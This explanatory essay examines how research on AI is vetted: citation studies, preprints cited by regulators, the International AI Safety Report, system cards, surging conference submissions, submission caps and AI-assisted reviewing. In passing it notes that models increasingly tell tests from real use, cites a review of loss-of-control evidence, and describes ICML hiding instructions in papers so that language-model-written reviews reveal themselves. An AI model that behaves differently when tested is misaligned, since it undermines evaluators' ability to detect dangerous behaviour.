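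| Grade | Conferences in the sample | Citations per conference paper | Journals in the sample | Citations per journal paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 45 | 9.5 | 29 | 7.0 |
| A | 119 | 4.8 | 65 | 4.8 |
| B | 221 | 2.7 | 85 | 3.5 |
| C | 245 | 1.8 | 111 | 2.6 |

Papers at A* conferences had 36 percent more citations than papers in A* journals, and more than five times as many as papers at C conferences. Papers in the top grade of journals had less than three times as many citations as those in the bottom grade. Citation rates also varied much more among A* conferences than among A* journals, so even the top grade of conferences includes venues with quite different citation rates.

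In Vrettas and Sanderson's data, conference papers average roughly 3.6 citations and journal papers roughly 4.3 when each grade is weighted by its number of papers. Vrettas and Sanderson conclude that there is little difference overall, based on averages of 4.7 for conferences and 4.5 for journals. Those averages give all four grades equal weight, although two thirds of the conference papers came from B and C conferences.

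That is still far from Franceschet's gap of more than seven to one. The database probably explains much of the difference, since Web of Science covers journals much better than conferences. When a database omits a conference paper, it also omits the citations that paper makes. Even in Franceschet's data, two thirds of the citations to conference papers came from other conference papers.

*Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*, a smaller study, covered about 8,000 papers in artificial intelligence, machine learning and two neighbouring fields. According to Vrettas and Sanderson's summary, it found that the most cited conferences only matched A journals, while A* journals did better than any conference. All three studies predate most of machine learning's growth, and none compares software engineering with machine learning.

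### What citations can't separate

If the imagined team's paper on a coding agent appears at a famous conference and attracts 200 citations, there are at least three possible reasons for the citations. The reviewers may have recognised a good paper, the team may have sent its best work there, or the conference may have brought the paper extra readers. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that conferences with lower acceptance rates had more citations per paper, but could not distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require a conference to accept some papers at random.

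There is some evidence that exposure affects citations. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) ranked papers submitted to ICLR 2020 by review score and by citation rate. The two rankings were related across all submissions, but much of this came from a sharp divide in citation rates between accepted and rejected papers. The correlation was only 0.17 among accepted posters, 0.22 among rejected and retracted papers, and practically zero among papers chosen for a talk or a spotlight. The paper attributes the divide mainly to publicity from the conference.

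Publicity is a plausible explanation, but area chairs may also have noticed strengths that the scores did not reflect. As at NeurIPS, the narrow range of scores within each group may have weakened the correlations. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that many papers ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2019 were still heavily cited, though some may have appeared elsewhere later.

Social media creates the same difficulty. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) examined recommendations on X, including those of one influencer who had shared 9,171 different papers, more than most conferences publish in a year. Some earlier studies in other fields found that papers mentioned on Twitter collected more citations, but randomised trials, in which the papers to be tweeted were picked by chance, found no significant effect. People with large followings also seem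 to choose papers that would do well anyway. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers or more citations of their own shared papers with higher impact.

### How reviews of AI coding tools rank their sources

No published study appears to have compared the readership of software-engineering and machine-learning papers about the same AI tools. Literature reviews give some idea of which sources researchers trust. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, puts peer-reviewed publications in its first tier of evidence and names TSE, TOSEM, EMSE, ICSE, FSE and ASE among them. It names no machine-learning venue, though a NeurIPS paper would presumably qualify. Preprints with a full account of their methods come second, as provisional evidence, followed by industry reports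 and then blogs.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by instructing an AI system in ordinary language, cites 123 sources, including 15 peer-reviewed papers, 13 preprints and 16 independent research reports. It gives the most weight to peer-reviewed work and to a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is sensible because random assignment protects against some errors that peer reviewers can't fix. Less sensibly, the review also ranks newspapers and magazines above preprints, so a news story about a preprint would count for more than the preprint.

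People writing a literature review can also check preprints themselves. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) included preprints because landmark papers might never be submitted to a journal or conference. It applied the usual standards of its field's venues, kept three of the 78 preprints it found on arXiv, and marked them with a symbol. Judging preprints this way takes expertise that readers outside the field usually lack.

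### Three documents that look the same

ICLR's program chairs hope that acceptance can reassure outsiders, but it can do so only if outsiders can tell which papers a conference has accepted. Preprints, conference papers and many company reports are all PDFs with an abstract, charts and a long list of references. Authors often format a preprint with a conference's or publisher's template before anyone has reviewed it.

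*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies the evidence that people send to American regulators. An official could easily take its preprint for an ACM publication. The first page carries a notice licensing publication rights to ACM, with a copyright date of 2018, although the paper cites events from 2025. Another line describes it only as a manuscript submitted to ACM. A researcher would recognise the leftovers of a template, but an official might not.

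*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) sorts sources by the claims they can support. The table applies those categories to the imagined coding agent.

| Source | What it can support | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Methods and measured results | It fixed 40 percent of these 500 bugs under the stated conditions |
| Preprint | Ideas and claims that still need validation | The same figure, before reviewers have examined it |
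| Company's paper | What the company says happened in use | Its own programmers closed more bug reports |
| Product documentation | That a feature exists | The agent can run a project's tests |
| Survey | How many people use a tool, and what they think of it | Most users believe it saves them time |

These categories are useful but too rigid for some preprints. The preprint on emergent misalignment, for instance, contained control experiments that other teams could build on immediately. A reader with no technical training would have struggled to tell it from a preprint that lacked such experiments.

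### What reaches regulators

American agencies normally have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the cited sources and help classify them. Preprints accounted for 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9 percent. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (43.5 percent) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The rest did not necessarily fail review, since many were recent and some authors may never have submitted theirs.

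Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between types of commenter in how much they relied on preprints, after allowing for differences between individual organisations. But when companies cited their own research, 75 of 117 citations (64 percent) were to preprints, compared with 39 percent for universities. The sample is small, and Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a question for further study. Companies also cited websites about six times as often as research articles, so a preprint is one of the more formal sources a regulator is likely to receive from them.

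Academic writing on AI policy also draws on preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) searched Web of Science for papers mentioning "AI" and "policy". Among American papers, the share citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from 2.8 percent in 2015 to 50.4 percent in 2023, then fell to 37.8 percent in 2024. The search may have picked up purely technical papers, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

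Officials may seldom consult the research itself. Overton, a database of policy documents on all subjects, covers more than 1,100 government sources. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that only 4.7 percent of the government documents in Overton cited any scholarly work. Much of what governments know about AI research probably reaches them through advisers, news coverage and summaries. Suh and colleagues cite work suggesting that many company preprints get wide press coverage before formal review.

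### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent summary for governments, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, began with a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), acknowledged that some of its sources had not been peer-reviewed because the field moves so fast. It promised to cite only high-quality sources and listed six signs of quality, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated. The signs are an original contribution, proper engagement with earlier work, good-faith consideration of objections, methods that are explained and defended, stated limitations, and influence on other scientists.

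A careful reader can assess the first five from the text of a paper, much as a conference reviewer would, without anyone having rerun the experiment. Influence is a weaker sign, because a famous laboratory can draw attention to a mistaken result as easily as to a sound one.

In the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put an asterisk beside references with ties to industry. In a table of AI systems near the beginning, 11 of the 12 references for language systems have one. The asterisk marks a possible conflict of interest but doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the source. The edition has 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing on its findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a count of how many are preprints or company documents.

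Outside specialists read early drafts of the safety report. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then read a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose systems the report assesses, though the writers decided which comments to accept. This kind of review is good at catching a misread paper or a one-sided summary, but much less likely to catch contaminated test data in a cited study.

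Some risks have little peer-reviewed research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) appraised studies of abilities and behaviour that might let AI systems escape human control. It describes this literature as small, fast-moving and dominated by preprints and reports, so excluding unreviewed sources would have removed much of the available evidence. Databases do not index preprints and reports consistently, and a keyword search would have missed many of them. The paper therefore started from existing surveys and prioritised influential studies. It scored their quality with a published rubric, so other people can add a missing study and update the result.

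### Evidence that goes through no journal or conference

A company that releases a new AI model often publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute publish reports on models they have tested. Researchers also post experiments and arguments on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Most of this work never goes to a journal or conference.

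Companies publish system cards without peer review partly because a card is most useful on the day people start using the model, and ICSE's review would take months. A company may also let a few outsiders test a model before release, when no conference reviewer could repeat the tests. Some details, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, have to stay confidential. The 2025 safety report says companies cite both commercial and safety concerns when they limit what they share. Outsiders can rarely tell which concern explains a particular omission. Companies also have self-interested reasons to publish quickly, and Suh and colleagues mention recruiting and influencing public opinion.

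A company can publish a system card without peer review, so it decides for itself which tests to report. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Testing only with safeguards may hide the serious damage a model could do if somebody got around them, while testing only without them may make the model look more dangerous than the version people use. The paper also found that companies used different methods and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. A conference reviewer might have asked for the missing tests.

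Testing by outsiders is the best substitute for review, and is better in one respect because evaluators can run the model instead of reading about it. The 2025 safety report warns that evaluators often need more time, and more direct access to models and training data, than companies provide. The 2026 edition adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Even a competent evaluator with full access could therefore miss dangerous behaviour.

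Published data and methods let people outside the project check a claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a rubric that scores a paper only on its text and the material it links to. Scorers ignore the authors' reputation, give no credit for data "available on request", and choose the lower score when in doubt. This is a fair way to judge how much a reader can verify. But an honest report on a confidential model would probably score low, so a low score doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

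Public criticism takes little effort and can begin within hours of publication. On a forum, objections often appear below the post. As with preprints, though, obscure work may attract no critics, so a lack of published objections is reassuring only if competent people have looked for faults.

### What an acceptance label is worth

An official who learns that ICSE or NeurIPS accepted a paper knows that several researchers read it and that a committee found its claims credible and interesting enough to publish. That is useful to someone who doesn't know the subject, but it does not mean that anyone ran the code, repeated the experiment or tested the models now on sale. Acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is among the best. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) simulated ICLR 2027 and estimated that about 41 percent of accepted papers would not get in if reviewers made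 no errors.

A missing label is even harder to interpret. The paper may be under review, may have been rejected, or may come from a company that saw no reason to submit it. To an outsider, successful tests by people uninvolved in the work should count for more than acceptance. When a decision can't wait for such tests, the outsider has to act on a provisional claim and be ready to revise the decision.

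Bengio faced this problem with the 2025 safety report. After the writing finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication in January, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. No journal or conference had reviewed the results, but Bengio added a note telling governments that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. The results suggested that models could improve by using more computing power on each problem, and that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. Bengio also warned that there was no public information about how o3 would handle practical, open-ended tasks.

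A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that the extra computing power had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This supported the main inference Bengio had given governments about the direction of progress, though it did not verify each of OpenAI's early scores. The warning was also justified, since the 2026 edition found that pre-release tests often seemed to overstate how useful a system would be in practice.

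## Whether peer review can keep up with the number of papers

Acceptance can reassure an outsider only if the reviewers had time to read the paper. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes that a proper review takes two hours. At that rate, three reviews of every 2026 submission would take about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, and about three quarters of that time would be spent on papers the conference rejects.

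ICLR is growing even faster. It received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite a Nature report that the 2027 conference looked set to receive more than 60,000. Hiemstra (2026) gives the same number and shares another researcher's post saying this is more than ICLR received in all its earlier years combined. Neither source's figure for 2027 is an official count, and the number of valid submissions may be lower.

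The table compares ICSE with other venues. The figures for ICML and CHI come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The figures for AAAI, a large general AI conference, come from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for arXiv come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Average growth per year |
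|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | About 60,000 (2027) | About 200% |
| AAAI | About 15,000 (2025) | More than 30,000 (2026) | About 100% |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56% |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 (2025) | 30,709 (2026) | 42% |
| arXiv, September only | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 40% |
| ICSE, first cycle only | 504 (2025) | 654 (2026) | 30% |
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) | 28% |

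ICSE's growth is slow only by comparison with machine learning. NeurIPS grew by an average of 24 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. The ICSE figure covers one of two submission cycles, so it could partly reflect authors moving from one deadline to the other. But ICSE is so much smaller that its committee can handle the growth by inviting more colleagues. If three people read each paper, 150 more submissions require 450 more reviews, whereas the extra papers at NeurIPS in 2026 required more than 27,000. AAAI had to recruit over 28,000 people to review and oversee its 2026 submissions, nearly three times as many people as the year before.

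### A growing field and papers written with AI

ICLR's program chairs point out that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. NeurIPS submissions rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, an average of 27 percent a year. If they had continued to grow by 24 to 27 percent in 2026, NeurIPS would have received roughly 27,000 papers. It received 3,000 to 4,000 more than that, which is less than half of the year's increase. Researchers were already using AI in earlier years, so this excess doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote.

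ICLR's jump is much harder to explain by the growth of the field, since the number of researchers can't have tripled in a year. Public funding hasn't risen much either. Schöning points out in *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?* that government research budgets in OECD countries grew by only 0.6 percent in 2023 and 0.5 percent in 2024, though this leaves out China. Resubmissions account for some of the total. At ICML 2026, 18,109 papers were rejected or withdrawn, and many presumably then went to NeurIPS or ICLR.

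AI also lets researchers write more papers. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a news story, cites research in Science that found productivity increases of up to 89.3 percent among researchers who had adopted language models. Some of the additional papers are probably good, but others are unfinished. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers that contained unfilled blanks or described their own results as placeholders. One had notes in five tables about replacing simulated values with real ones. Shah cautions that such notes don't prove that AI wrote the paper or that anyone meant to deceive. They also don't show how common invented results are, because a slightly more careful author would have deleted them.

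When ten TMLR submissions were heading for desk rejection, Shah, an editor of the journal, also invited their authors to discuss the work. According to TMLR, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. The editors had already singled out these ten, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general.

### ICLR's limits and the autumn cull

ICLR responded with two limits for 2027. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions, and an author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. The chairs published the data behind both rules. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the program committee. (The figures are rough. A quarter of that group would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than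 the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole conference.)

The one-paper rule would not have reduced the 2026 workload much. About 40 percent of the papers without a reviewer came from authors with several such papers, and these made up 8 percent of all submissions. If each of those authors had submitted two, the rule would have blocked half of these papers, or 4 percent of all submissions. The chairs expected far more papers without a reviewer in 2027, so the rule may matter more now.

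Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers for 2026, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to so many papers, but they worried that a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers in large groups, who can't control how many papers their supervisor co-authors. The cap also makes it harder for one qualified researcher to be listed as an author on dozens of newcomers' papers. The chairs admit that such "gift authorship" is a drawback of the rules, which may also hurt experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. If nobody on the imagined team had published at a recognised conference, the team could submit its paper on the coding agent but would have to hold back a second one about contaminated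 tests.

Organisers also have to decide which papers to remove when authors exceed a submission cap. Suppose two researchers are each one paper over the limit and have one paper in common. Rejecting the shared paper brings both within the limit with one rejection instead of two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) applies this kind of optimisation to 11 years of ICLR data and reports up to 19 percent fewer unnecessary desk rejections, though keeping the most papers does not necessarily keep the best ones.

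Even with these limits, ICLR removed papers before full review in autumn 2026. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that scholars called the process unfair and accused leading conferences of taking a "guillotine" to papers. The organisers replied that they had to cut some papers because of an influx of poorly written, AI-generated work.

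Both sides could be right. Reviewers have limited time and should not have to spend it on papers full of placeholders. But a cull for poor quality depends on somebody's quick judgement, unlike a submission limit, which authors can check for themselves before the deadline. ICLR could test that judgement by sending a random sample of the culled papers to full review. If reviewers accepted hardly any of them, it would be much harder to call the cull arbitrary.

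### Limits at ACL, TMLR and arXiv

ACL tied the number of papers it reviews to the number of reviewers it has. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) took effect with the October 2026 cycle. The May round had drawn about 17,000 submissions, 38 percent of them from authors with no available publication record. Each paper must now name a qualified person who will review or chair. That person need not be an author, but must vouch that the paper is good enough for a leading conference. One person can support at most two papers, which means up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. Each author can also submit at most 20 papers per cycle, no more than five of them as first author.

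ACL's organisers considered giving newcomers one free submission, as ICLR does, but decided they did not have the capacity. Most people who submitted a paper without a supporting reviewer had submitted only one, so a limit of one each would have removed few of these papers. The lottery protects reviewers better than ICLR's rule, but a newcomer's good paper can now miss review by chance. ACL is trying to reduce that risk by accepting more kinds of experience as reviewer qualifications and by matching newcomers with mentors. Established authors also face a risk, because if their reviewer drops out without arranging a replacement, ACL desk-rejects every paper that person supports or has co-written.

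When TMLR opened in 2022, it had over 1,500 reviewers and calculated that they could handle 150 submissions a month. Cho and colleagues reported that submissions reached that rate in 2024, when the pool of reviewers had shrunk slightly, from 2,098 to 2,026. In June 2026, TMLR announced annual quotas for authors.

From January 2027, some authors will also have to pass an interview before their paper can go to reviewers. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that an automated system will ask the questions, to check whether authors can take responsibility for what they submitted. The interview tests the authors more than the evidence, since authors who understand their paper can still be wrong. It may also be harder for people who are nervous or not fluent in English. All authors will have to explain how the paper fits into their wider research plans. The journal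 will also relax its anonymity rules so that authors can submit working systems and other public material, though this means some reviewers will know whose work they are judging.

Like peer review, arXiv depends on volunteers, although preprints were meant to free authors from waiting for reviewers. Its moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support requests, and on 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Gault (2026) reports that submitters are also limited to three papers in progress at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and that careful authors can wait days or weeks as a result.

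The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so large collaborations can take turns uploading, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. A delay of a few weeks is still short compared with a journal's review, but arXiv had already tightened its rules several times within a year. It had stopped taking most surveys and position papers in computer science, required new authors to find an endorser, and announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

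Journals outside computing have similar problems. The American Journal of Political Science introduced a cap on submissions in November (*New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, 2026). *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a manuscript unread because it did not have enough reviewers. Switching from conferences to journals would therefore not solve the shortage of reviewers.

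### A simulation of limits and of staged review

Arbuzov and colleagues tested such limits in a simulation. They gave each paper a quality level and added enough random error to each review to reproduce the disagreement between committees in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. They also simulated authors of varying ability and ran the conference three times, so that some authors had a past acceptance. The 20-paper cap affects too few people to matter, so they tried a much stricter limit of two papers per lead author.

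| Rule | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Share of the best 3% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 6.0 | 91% |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% |
| Staged review, no limit | 100% | 3.4 | 99% |

In the simulation, ICLR's rule saved about 4 percent of reviewers' time and slightly reduced the number of excellent papers accepted. The newest authors made up 29 percent of the pool but led 76 percent of the papers the rule blocked. A past acceptance was a poor sign of ability because the reviews behind it were so noisy.

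This criticism of ICLR is probably too harsh. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and their simulation left out careless submissions, which are the main reason for the limits. In ICLR's real data, papers without a qualified reviewer did much worse than the rest. The simulation is more convincing about workload, since its estimate that the rule blocks 3.6 percent of papers is close to one based on ICLR's own figures.

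Under the proposed alternative, people would spend less time reviewing most papers. An AI system would first reject the fifth of submissions with the worst writing or reasoning. It would then draft a short summary of each remaining paper for the authors to correct. One author of every submission would have to serve as a reader, and each reader would rank summaries in sets of ten, so that 20 people ranked each paper. Each paper in the top 30 percent of submissions would go to three full reviewers, who would check whether it delivers what its summary claims.

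Under the present system, a paper that belongs in the top 10 percent but just below the top 3 percent has a 74 percent chance of acceptance. In the simulation, staged review would raise this to 95.5 percent, and a second committee would choose 73 percent of the same papers instead of half. The 3.4 hours per paper exclude the half hour that authors spend correcting a summary, so the actual saving is a little smaller.

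Nobody has measured how well people judge papers from such summaries. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that placing a summary in a set of ten is as reliable as a full review. When they made the placements three times as noisy, the 95.5 percent fell to 85.8, still above today's figure. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope already rank one another's proposals in sets of ten, so the procedure is practical. But proposals describe planned work, so ranking them doesn't involve judging whether results are right, as reviewing a paper does.

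A summary of the imagined paper would report that the agent fixed 40 percent of the bugs and its rival 30 percent. Twenty readers might rank the paper highly, but none of them could tell from the summary whether the model had seen the fixes in training. The full reviewers might find out, but by then a sounder paper with a less striking summary could already have been eliminated. Authors also have a reason to rank their competitors' papers low, which the simulation does not account for. A conference could try the scheme on a sample of papers alongside its normal review before relying on it.

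### Reviewers who use AI

Many reviewers already save time with language models, whether or not the rules allow it. ICML tested two policies in 2026. The strict one banned language models, and the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Of the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either the ban or the permissive policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban. This barely affected acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. The researchers also randomly assigned policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed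 by 0.002.

The experiment shows that the choice of policy mattered little to authors. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI changes reviews, because many reviewers broke the rules, so both groups included AI users and non-users. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use, such as identifying a paper's weaknesses.

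A standard way to allow for this is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

effect of using AI ≈ difference in scores between policies / difference in the share of reviewers using AI

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores between the two policies runs from −0.067 to 0.071. According to the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers used AI under the permissive policy and 22.5 percent under the ban, a difference of 69 percentage points. Dividing the interval by 0.69 gives a possible effect of AI use on scores of at most about 0.1 points in either direction, which is small.

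The researchers also ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the permissive policy, a difference of only 12.8 points. Dividing by 0.128 leaves room for an effect of about half a point in either direction, easily enough to change a decision. Neither measure is reliable, since people may not admit to breaking rules and detectors make mistakes. The calculation also treats using AI to polish a sentence the same as using it to judge a proof. Kim and colleagues rightly say that the policies did change behaviour, so widespread cheating cannot by itself explain the null result. But the experiment cannot rule out that AI makes some reviews better and others worse.

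Enforcement caught only a small share of violations. ICML hid instructions in the files it sent to reviewers under the ban, so that a language model given the paper would include two unusual phrases in its answer. This method flagged about 1.5 percent of 53,000 reviews, and the conference desk-rejected 497 papers by 398 offenders who were reviewing because they had submitted papers. Several survey respondents said the method was already obsolete. Reviewers who admitted improper use often blamed their workload, so giving them more papers is likely to make the problem worse.

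### AI reviews that the organisers provide

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. The system checked each paper in five stages, running code to test calculations and searching the web for related work, then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

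Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for exaggerating minor problems and making technical errors of their own. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Among committee members, 46.6 percent thought the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent thought it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their opinion of the paper.

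Respondents chose to take part, and nobody checked their opinions about accuracy against a known answer. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers, and their system found considerably more of them than a language model that was simply asked for a review. Human reviewers tend to do poorly on this task. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. An extra check for errors that costs under a dollar per paper seems well worth having, even if people have to dismiss some false alarms. TMLR began a similar trial in July 2026 and restricts its AI review to soundness.

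Letting AI decide is riskier. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which language models scored ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5 percent of the papers. However, this test is strict, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5 percent of the time would give ten identical scores about as often (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Such a model would be far more consistent than two human reviewers.

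Consistency has a drawback when one model judges every paper. Any blind spot in the model would affect the whole conference, and authors could learn to write for the model. CHI already uses a language model to help with desk rejections for 2027, and Echtler (2026) has asked the organisers to name the model and publish its instructions. Authors need this information to contest a decision, but it would also help them exploit the process.

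Andreas and colleagues explain that ICLR let authors get AI feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool for a week before the 2027 deadline, and that reviewers could not see the tool's comments. This feedback can improve papers without influencing decisions, but it doesn't reduce the number that people have to read.

### The leak of reviewers' names

Large conferences also depend on shared software, and a single fault can affect thousands of reviewers. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a flaw in OpenReview had exposed the names of its authors and reviewers. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45 percent of the conference's total. The next morning, the organisers found that a commenter had posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

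The organisers went back to the original scores because they could not trust any changes reviewers had made during the discussion. Reports suggested that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November. The simplest remedy was to start again with new reviewers, but the organisers decided against it because the extra work would have been unreasonable and would have disrupted other conferences.

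ICLR's organizers banned the person who had circulated the names and said they would desk-reject the papers of anyone who tried to collude. A smaller conference could have repeated its reviews, but doing so at ICLR would have required another 76,000.

### Finding and rewarding reviewers

Researchers have little reason to review well if nobody sees the work. *what is the purpose of acl conferences* (2026), a blog post, asks why anyone should spend unpaid hours on papers written mainly to improve somebody else's CV. Requiring authors to review produces more reviewers but does not make them care about the result.

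A junior program committee adds reviewers by having doctoral students and recent graduates review papers alongside senior members. Under the noise model from the NeurIPS experiments, if a junior reviewer's scores have twice the error variance of a senior's, two junior reviews contain as much information as one senior review. This helps when senior reviewers are scarce, and it gives the juniors experience. But the model covers only random error. ICLR's chairs warn that beginners may miss common mistakes in experimental design, and averaging several reviews won't reveal a mistake that none of the reviewers recognises. Someone senior therefore has to supervise, which is easier at ICSE than at a conference with 60,000 submissions.

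Under a reviewer credit system, researchers would earn a credit for each completed review and spend several to submit a paper. People who submit often would then have to review often, so the supply of reviews would grow with the number of papers. ACL's rule is a simple version, in which one person's service covers up to two submissions. Credits valid at both journals and conferences would also make journal reviewing more attractive, since it now brings hardly any public recognition. Newcomers would need a few free credits or a way to earn them by reviewing under supervision.

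It is hard to decide which reviews are good enough to earn credit. If every review earned the same credit, a reviewer could earn it in minutes by having a language model write the review. ICML already grades its reviewers and gave gold awards to the top quarter in 2026, so a conference could base credits on area chairs' ratings. But longer reviews tended to get higher ratings at ICML, and Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment in which people rated reviews more highly after researchers had padded them with useless text.
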